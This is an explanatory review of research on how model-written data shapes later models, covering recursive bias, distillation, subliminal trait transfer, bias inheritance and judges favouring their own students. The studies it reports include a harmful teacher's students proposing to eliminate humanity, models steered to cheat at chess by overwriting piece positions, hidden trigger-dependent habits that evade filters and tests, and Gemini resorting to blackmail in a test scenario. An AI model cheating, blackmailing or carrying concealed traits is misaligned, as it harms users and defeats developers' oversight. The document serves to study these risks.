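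A small calculation explains the delay. Suppose the first 1,000 real examples overstate some group's share by 10 percentage points. Each later round adds 100 unbiased real examples and 900 from the current model, which reproduces the average of whatever it trained on. Under accumulate, the kth batch multiplies the bias by (1 − 0.1/k), counting the original data as the first batch. Under replace, each new batch multiplies it by 0.9.

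| New batches | Bias under accumulate | Bias under replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | under 0.001 |

Keeping old data works very well against random error, but it also preserves the original bias and all the synthetic examples that repeat it. Replacing the data removes the bias much faster, but leaves each model with only 1,000 examples and a long-run squared random error about five times that of a single batch. A developer who knows which early data are biased can avoid this choice by removing those data and the output of models that learned from them.

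Labels made by a chain of models can cause another error that more data may not fix. Researchers who work with thousands of variables, such as measurements of gene activity, often rank them by how strongly each is associated with the label, then train the final model on only the top few hundred. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study what happens when the labels come from a chain of models in which the first learned from real labels and each later one learned from the previous model's labels.

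In the main setting, each labelling model trains on fewer examples than there are variables, so it can recover only part of the pattern in its predecessor's labels. If the variables are unrelated and have equal variance, the expected share it recovers is the number of examples divided by the number of variables. With 900 examples and 1,000 variables, 90% of the original signal survives one generation on average, and 35% survives ten. Noise in the labels also makes irrelevant variables look useful. Eventually a relevant variable drops out of the few hundred that look most useful, and the final model can't use it, even if the researchers train that model on real labels.

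Zhang and Chen repeated the process on a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements from only 71 samples, using three ranking methods. With each method, the selected variables moved away from those it would have selected using real labels, and the final models predicted less well.

Accumulating data helps if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the pooled data, because a larger pool makes the ranking more precise. But when variables are correlated, passing labels from model to model can reverse the order, and more data from the same pool will only reinforce the wrong ranking. Giving a fixed fraction of the examples real labels keeps some of the original signal in every generation, but a weak signal can still be lost in the noise if the sample doesn't grow.

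### The AI-written share of the web

Most of these results depend on the real share r, which developers who collect text from the web can only estimate. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues put this at a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. The figure is a poor guide to how much web text is synthetic, because many of the words presumably stayed in private conversations, it leaves out other companies' models, and it is almost three years old. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found synthetic material in web pages, benchmark datasets and crowdworkers' annotations.

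An estimate of the share on published pages usually depends on a detector, and the detector's errors can change the answer considerably. Suppose a detector flags 30% of new pages, and it wrongly flags 2% of those that people wrote. If it catches 80% of AI-written pages, the true share is

(30 − 2)/(80 − 2) ≈ 36%.

If the detector catches only 60% of AI-written pages, the share is 48%. Researchers can measure the catch rate on text from models they know, but newer models or light editing may lower it. Many pages are also partly human and partly AI, such as an article that a person wrote and a model polished, or a model's draft that a person corrected. To report a single percentage, researchers have to count each of these pages as either human or AI. Even an accurate figure for new pages wouldn't give the share in a training set, because developers also use older text and remove much of what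 they collect.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for assessing a whole collection of text instead of individual pages. The tool measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases tail off, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models, then compares the results with writing from before generative models became common. It ranked test collections by how contaminated they were, even when the text came from unseen model families. However, legal, medical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, and a simple cutoff produced false alarms four times as often as intended. A better-calibrated cutoff brought the rate close to the target.

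In Turgeman and Tirer's model, whether such detection is worth the effort may depend on how much of the new data is synthetic. If most new data are real, removing the synthetic part improves accuracy only by a limited factor, however large the pool grows. If 90% are synthetic, a pool of a million samples contains about 100,000 real ones but estimates the mean only about as well as 100 real samples would. Perfect detection would let the developer use all 100,000.

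It is much harder to tell whether AI-written web text has harmed a released model. Shumailov and colleagues' experiment and the one in the February 2026 paper both used models with about 125 million parameters, and the researchers chose the mixture that each generation trained on. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they trained a small model on contaminated text, but that text came from a single generation of models rather than a long chain.

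Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically, although developers commonly train them on web data that may include earlier models' output. This is evidence against a catastrophic loss of quality so far, but not against smaller losses, which larger models, more computing power and better data selection could have outweighed. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't rise catastrophically, because developers keep their old data and the quality of the data is improving. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how fast, and they warn that the loss may affect minority groups most. A direct test would be to train one model on a set of web pages and an otherwise identical model on the same set without the AI-written pages, then compare them on rare facts and unusual styles as well as on average error.

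## What a student model inherits from its teacher

AI-written text can get into a training set by accident, when a developer collects pages from the web. Developers also deliberately train models on another model's output. This is called distillation, and in it a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which may be an earlier version of the same model, a larger model or a competitor's. The student may acquire the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills.

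### Probabilities, answers and reasoning

At every step, a language model gives a probability to each token it might write next. Suppose a teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time, "Sydney" 8% and other words 2%. A developer who distils on probabilities gives the student all these figures as the label. The student's loss at this step is

−0.90 · ln p(Canberra) − 0.08 · ln p(Sydney) − …,

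where p is the student's own probability for each word. The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including the 8% for Sydney.

A developer who distils on written answers gives the student only the word the teacher wrote. If the teacher names Canberra as Australia's capital in 90% of examples and Sydney in 8%, the student's loss is −ln p(Canberra) in the former and −ln p(Sydney) in the latter. Averaged over many examples, this equals the loss from training on the teacher's probabilities, provided that the developer keeps every answer. Both methods therefore pass on the same error in the long run, but training on probabilities does so with less noise and from fewer examples.

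Reasoning traces are the steps a teacher writes before its answer. If a student trains on a 500-word solution, every word is a label. The developer can check that the final answer is correct, but this doesn't remove the teacher's habits from the rest of the text.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it by giving its own probabilities for the words. Although the student never trains on text the teacher wrote, the 8% probability the teacher gives Sydney can affect the student's training whenever it writes about Australia's capital.

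### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that become rules

Suppose four teachers label comments as toxic or harmless, and each mislabels 10% of them. One comment in ten is in a particular dialect. The student has plenty of examples, can recognise the dialect, and learns to give each kind of comment its most common label.

| Teacher's errors on the dialect | Teacher's errors on other comments | Student's errors on the dialect | Student's errors overall |
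|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 100% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The first teacher makes errors at random. It labels 90% of every kind of comment correctly, so the student learns the correct labels and the carry-over factor is 0. The last teacher mislabels every comment in the dialect. The student sees no correct labels for those comments, so it learns the mistake as a rule and the factor is 1. The third teacher mislabels 60% of comments in the dialect and its student mislabels 100%, although the two have the same overall accuracy. A student that reproduced this teacher's probabilities and drew its answers from them would also mislabel 60%.

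Real students don't always follow this pattern. A student that trains too long on a small dataset may memorise random mistakes. A student that can't recognise the dialect can't learn the last teacher's rule, and it may label the dialect correctly because 90% of all the labels are right. Greater ability can therefore help a student copy a teacher's mistakes as well as avoid them.

Researchers at OpenAI tested how far a strong student can outgrow a weak teacher. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models on labels from much smaller ones and measured

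(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, and half of the teacher's extra error has carried over.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required a modified loss that let the student keep its own confident answers where they contradicted the labels. Students trained on weak labels did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. GPT-4 had already learned much about the language tasks from its original training data, so it needed the weak labels mainly to identify which task to do. A student without such independent knowledge has no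 basis for correcting a systematic mistake in the labels.

### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

A student can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

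To make the teacher, the researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an instruction saying that it loved owls. They asked it to write sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that didn't fit a strict format, which left no words in the data. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on the numbers and asked this student about its favourite animal in many different ways. They repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees.

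*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on just any list of numbers would not have had the same effect.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

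Code and reasoning traces also transmitted traits. In the reasoning test, a harmful teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of harmful intent. Students trained on these solutions still became harmful, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

The filters might have missed subtle references to owls or harm. To check, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the traits in the data, gave models the data as examples in a prompt, and read many of the examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed a trait. The strongest evidence against a missed reference is that the data affected some models and not others. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers referred to the trait, Qwen2.5 should have been able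 to learn it too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and its teacher began with the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

Suppose the teacher's fine-tuning changed the shared weights by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix of numbers that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by approximately JΔ. The student starts from the original weights and takes one step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

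Δ_S = η · JᵀJΔ.

To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · Δ_S = η · |JΔ|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the teacher's change Δ was a small step that made "owl" a more likely answer, the student's step also makes it more likely or leaves it unchanged.

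If the student and teacher start from different weights, the matrix relating the student's weights to its outputs differs from the teacher's, and the product can be negative. The proof also doesn't determine how far the student moves, and it covers only one step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. Cloud and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits, although its training included neither pictures of digits nor the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

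*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect inside language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" causes. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students lost nearly all of the preference. When they added the shift without giving the instruction, students still acquired the preference.

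Steering vectors help predict which traits a student will inherit. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and the students didn't acquire those preferences. The vectors also depend on the model. Steering a model with its own vector made numbers from a teacher based on the same model easier to predict, but a vector from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

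The link between owls and particular numbers may be an accident of one model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tests this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should create more accidental links, and it did make the transfer substantially stronger.

### When the effect fails and when it crosses between models

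In most of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

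Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows an inherited trait depends on the surrounding text. In one test, they trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when given the same prompt, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty, compared with 9% for the untrained model. They conclude that the effect is fragile. A developer's safety test could therefore miss an inherited trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training.

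*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding about ranks, arguing that each rank needs its own learning rate. When the researchers tuned the rates separately, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

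Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the effect, letting students acquire a preference they had barely shown without the penalty. Adding distinct examples increased transfer too, but repeating the same ones didn't have the same effect. Training all the weights required orders of magnitude more data to produce transfer than training a rank-2 add-on. Developers often use low ranks and penalties to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much, so these precautions could make hidden transfer worse. However, Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a developer should expect.

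Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose training history they could control. They tried many training settings and counted the students that gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
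|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer through written numbers is far weaker without them. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out every student that failed to beat all the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

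Part of the signal is in how often each number appears, because a teacher with a favourite animal writes certain numbers more often than usual. Tang and colleagues generated new lists with the teacher's number frequencies but no other pattern. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

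On-policy distillation transfers traits between different models much more easily. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears and had them score text written by students based on other models. The student acquired the preference in 26 of the 30 pairs, and in 13 it acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher based on its own model.

This transfer is easier to explain because the student still trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal words after the researchers had removed mentions of the animal from the text. A developer who checks only the training text would miss those probabilities. The teacher that preferred bears ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens,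 transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes.

Harmful behaviour also passes from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own text and receives only the teacher's scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with teacher and student starting from the same weights. A student trained this way became more harmful than one trained on the teacher's written answers. The teacher largely determined which kinds of request drew harmful answers from the student, while the training text determined how many harmful answers it gave. A well-behaved teacher could also make a harmful student safe again by the same method.

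A preference can also spread from text to pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, then used the student as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. The generator drew that animal more often than it did with the original model, although preferences for colours and styles had no such effect. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers planted the trait themselves. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that biases that arise naturally may transfer differently.

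### Skills and conditional habits

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated behaviour can pass through unrelated text.

Researchers trained one teacher to count the letters in a list of words, a task that the original model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, usually gets wrong. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 60% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model and 95% for the teacher. Students trained on the original model's answers to the same requests didn't improve.

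In another experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat in a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained only on its number sequences, using its probabilities, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

In both cases, the student acquired about half of the change the researchers had made to the teacher. If each student became the next teacher and passed on the same share, the trait would fade within a few generations, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a second generation.

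An inherited habit can also depend on a trigger. One teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, and its student learned from number sequences that contained no names or French. The student answered in French to 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. A test using only men's names would not have detected the habit.

The form of the labels made a large difference on the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the teacher's written words learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but its predictions were useless.

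### Social bias in model-written examples

Model-written examples can contain social bias openly, so the bias doesn't need a hidden channel to reach the student. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write training examples with several kinds of gender or cultural bias. They then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of these and real examples, with the biased text making up between 5% and 50% of the total.

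One task was to identify people's professions from short biographies. Adding the biased text made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women, at every proportion tested. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, with a larger increase for men. The bias grew over several rounds of writing and retraining, and performance eventually declined for the majority groups as well.

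When culturally biased text made up 10% or 20% of the data, the model generally became better at tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but it became worse at closely related tasks, such as detecting misogyny. A developer who measured only average performance on the loosely related tasks could conclude that the model-written data had helped.

In most of these tests, the researchers asked for biased text, so the results show what happens when such text enters the data, not how much bias an ordinary developer would introduce. They also requested some biographies without mentioning gender or trying to balance the sexes. In the hiring task, this neutral-sounding request produced the largest disparities.

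Labels from a model can have a similar effect even when people wrote the texts. *Cyborg Data* (2025) uses a large model to score essays by school pupils, then trains smaller models on a mixture of that model's scores and the original ones. The average effect on the smaller models' scores was positive, but comparisons by gender, disability, family income and whether the pupil was still learning English showed a negative bias, which grew with the share of model-made scores.

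### Carry-over in released models

Li and colleagues cite a culture-specific language model whose fine-tuning data was more than half synthetic text. Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model behaves badly at any point in its development, the data it writes could pass the problem on to later versions. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed their study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents of this kind are more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

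OpenAI documented one such accident, involving a harmless trait, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, the company found that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses.

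The model's habit of using creature words came from a reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured some answers with creature words, the model used those words more often, and some of its answers became examples for later fine-tuning.

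OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

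This is good evidence that a habit can persist from one released model to the next, and that model-written examples containing it reached the successor's training data. We can't tell from it how much of the habit came from those examples, because OpenAI didn't report training GPT-5.5 without them, and the reward itself may have continued to affect the new model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to isolating the effect of the examples in an informal research update from 2026. The team studied two faults in Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and, when asked to summarise documents dated 2026, sometimes treated the date as wrong. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One run used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used the answers from Olmo's own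 training data.

Both faults appeared in students trained on the Gemini answers but not in those trained on the Olmo ones. Since the prompts and the base model were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. When the team used answers from other models, including two Chinese ones, the student's results moved in the same direction as the teacher's. A third trait, a tendency to express negative emotions, didn't show this pattern.

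The important prompts for confusion about dates were those that mentioned dates, and for blackmail they were those that involved role-play. Each set made up roughly 5% to 10% of the data. Using Gemini's answers for one of these sets and Olmo's for everything else was enough to produce the corresponding fault. When the researchers deleted the set but kept Gemini's other answers, the fault remained at almost the same level. Replacing Gemini's answers in the set with Olmo's removed it. A developer who deletes bad examples may therefore need to replace them with good ones.

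The team took its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting weights. That argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found transfer between models with different starting weights. But a few relevant prompts had a large effect, which still suggests that much of the influence came from the content of the answers.

### Bias across five GPT generations

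If successors commonly inherited their predecessors' biases and added new ones, newer models might be expected to be more biased. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, compared 12 models by having each one invent 10,000 people, with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then measured how strongly the first four attributes predicted the other four, using Cramér's V:

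V = √(χ² / (n · min(k − 1, r − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the combinations differ from what chance would produce, n is the number of invented people, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. V is 0 if the two attributes, such as gender and occupation, are unrelated, and 1 if they are as closely linked as possible. The researchers rescaled V so that a score above 1 counts as a very large bias.

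The average bias score fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.707 for GPT-4 and 0.678 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant, but both scored significantly lower than the other three. Size mattered about as much as generation. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its series, scored 0.707, the same as GPT-4.

Even a steady rise wouldn't have shown that the models inherited bias from one another. Other differences between versions could explain it, as they could the stronger biases in newer models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite. All the models also learned partly from human writing that contains the same stereotypes. If the new bias e can differ between versions in the recurrence from the first section, b(t+1) = e + g·b(t), then for any carry-over factor g, some series of new biases reproduces the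 scores exactly, so the scores can't determine g.

| Assumed carry-over factor | New bias in GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The models inherit none of their bias in the first row and nearly all of it in the last. We can't distinguish these two cases from the scores alone, because nobody knows how biased each model would have been without text from its predecessors.

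## Filters and judges that decide which data survive

When a user keeps one of four replies from a chatbot, that choice labels the reply as worth learning from, and the other three never reach the next training set. Each kept reply may be as good as a person's writing, but the kept replies as a group can differ sharply from the full set the chatbot wrote.

Many models calculate a probability for each possible answer, then follow a rule to pick one before anyone sees an answer. Suppose people would call 60% of a certain kind of borderline comment toxic and 40% harmless, nothing in the text shows which verdict a given comment would get, and a model learns this split exactly. If the model draws labels in proportion to its probabilities, they will also split 60/40, but if it always picks the most likely label, it will label every such comment toxic.

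As with the doctors and nurses in the first section, always choosing the most likely label is more accurate than sampling labels in proportion to their probability, so a developer who compares the two rules on accuracy will choose the one that distorts the next dataset. Suppose the dataset starts with 1,000 human labels, and every round adds 200 labels from people and 800 from the latest model. With proportional sampling, the share labeled toxic stays near 60%. With the most likely label, it rises to 76% after one round and 89% after ten, and only the human labels added each round keep it from passing 92%.

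### Copying the mix or sharpening it

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the model's answers have nearly the same bias as its training data, whatever labels those data contain. The largest possible gap between the two biases is δ, the quantity in their bound from the first section. A model that has learned the probabilities to within 2 points and samples from them has a δ of about 2 points. In the 60/40 example, always choosing the most likely label gives a δ of at least 40 points. With four model labels for every human one, the bound on total amplification is then five times δ, or at least 200 points, which is too large to rule out any amount of amplification.

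Taori and Hashimoto tested this on three tasks. In one, a classifier sorted small pictures into ten classes, and half of the pictures showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset grew tenfold. The stability is surprising because the classifier always gave its most likely label. They point to a conjecture that a network which fits its training labels perfectly, noise included, tends to reproduce the same mix of labels on similar new cases, so that in effect it behaves like a sampler.

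Gender labels were much less stable. The model described photographs of activities such as cooking. For activities that already had more women than men, the true share of women was 70%, but the first model gave the label "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Labels for activities with more men shifted toward "male" at the same time, so much of the change might not have shown up in an overall count of men and women.

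For text, the researchers had GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Human completions averaged 0.1 quotation marks. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over about a dozen rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That exceeded the theoretical bound, whose conditions beam search doesn't meet. Under beam search, toxicity fell from 14.5% of completions to 11.5%, while 23% of human completions were toxic, so amplification can make a model look better behaved while taking it further from its data.

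Training the beam-search model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, cut the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. It also made the text less coherent and raised the memorisation rate from 11% to 25%.

### Keeping what people like

In these experiments every model answer went back into the dataset, but Taori and Hashimoto note that real users post the outputs they prefer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out the effects of this selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures.

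Suppose a user sees K pictures, x₁ to x_K. The chance of keeping picture x is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)),

where the reward r measures how much the user likes a picture. The next model trains on the kept pictures. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising until all the pictures have the same reward. The final model produces only the best-liked kinds of picture that the first model could make. Kinds that tie for first place survive in their original proportions, and everything else disappears.

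Even a weak preference shifts the mix of data that survives. Suppose half of a model's pictures are sunsets and half are street scenes. Each request produces two pictures, and the user keeps one. A user who gets one of each keeps the sunset 60% of the time. If p is the current share of sunsets, their share of the pictures kept to train the next model is p + 0.2·p(1 − p).

| Training data for the next model | Sunsets after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
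|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept pictures only | 55% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% kept pictures, 10% original data | 55% | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Half kept pictures, half original data | 53% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

These users would choose a street scene two times in five, but without original data they end up with a model that never draws one. This happens faster when users choose from more than two pictures per request. With four, the share of sunsets rises from 50% to 57.5% in the first round, and with an unlimited number it rises to 60%.

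Ferbach and colleagues show that, in that unlimited case, t rounds of selecting the preferred outputs have the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting a model to people's preferences. That method rewards outputs people like but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Here the penalty has a weight of 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

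Including original data in the training set partly restrains the model, as the table shows. The proof that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data applies only when kept pictures make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of pictures users choose among (so less than a quarter when they choose among four). The half-and-half mixture in the table just misses this sufficient condition but still settles.

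To test the theory, the researchers repeatedly generated 50,000 small images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the model moved towards drawing only airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The classifier was surer about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were original, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues connect the confidence result to work by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), which found that training on synthetic data can amplify bias.

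A "quality" filter that gives higher scores to one group's way of writing could affect groups of people as this filter affected classes of image, even if nobody rewards the favored group directly.

The theory assumes that users' preferences are fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), they drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without original data, the outcome depends on the starting point, because any item with a large enough early lead can shift users' preferences towards itself and come to dominate. With enough original data in each round, the loop reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. Users may also pick misleading samples deliberately. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulates this and finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect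 the model.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Developers increasingly use language models to choose which data to keep, since a model can compare thousands of answers cheaply. The same few models also generate much of the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines how a judge model grades a model trained on the judge's own output.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students' replies in pairs. To score a pair of students, the researchers divided each student's win rate from its own teacher by the average of its win rates from both teachers, subtracted 1, and averaged the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those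 judged by the other, the score is 60/50 − 1, or 20%.

| Teachers that also act as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The score can't show which judge is responsible, because one student's extra wins in a two-way contest are the other's extra losses. Both halves of the score therefore reflect the same disagreement between the judges. A score of 20% could mean that both judges favour their own students, or that one does and the other is neutral.

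Other results fit leakage better. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and to 2.8% when it came from an older series. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them, the score was 5.2%.

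The leakage probably occurs through style. The judges did little better than guessing at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, paraphrasing the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with one right answer, such as mathematics.

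The best evidence comes from comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on the output of GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of human-labelled examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but instructing the judge to avoid the bias had no effect.

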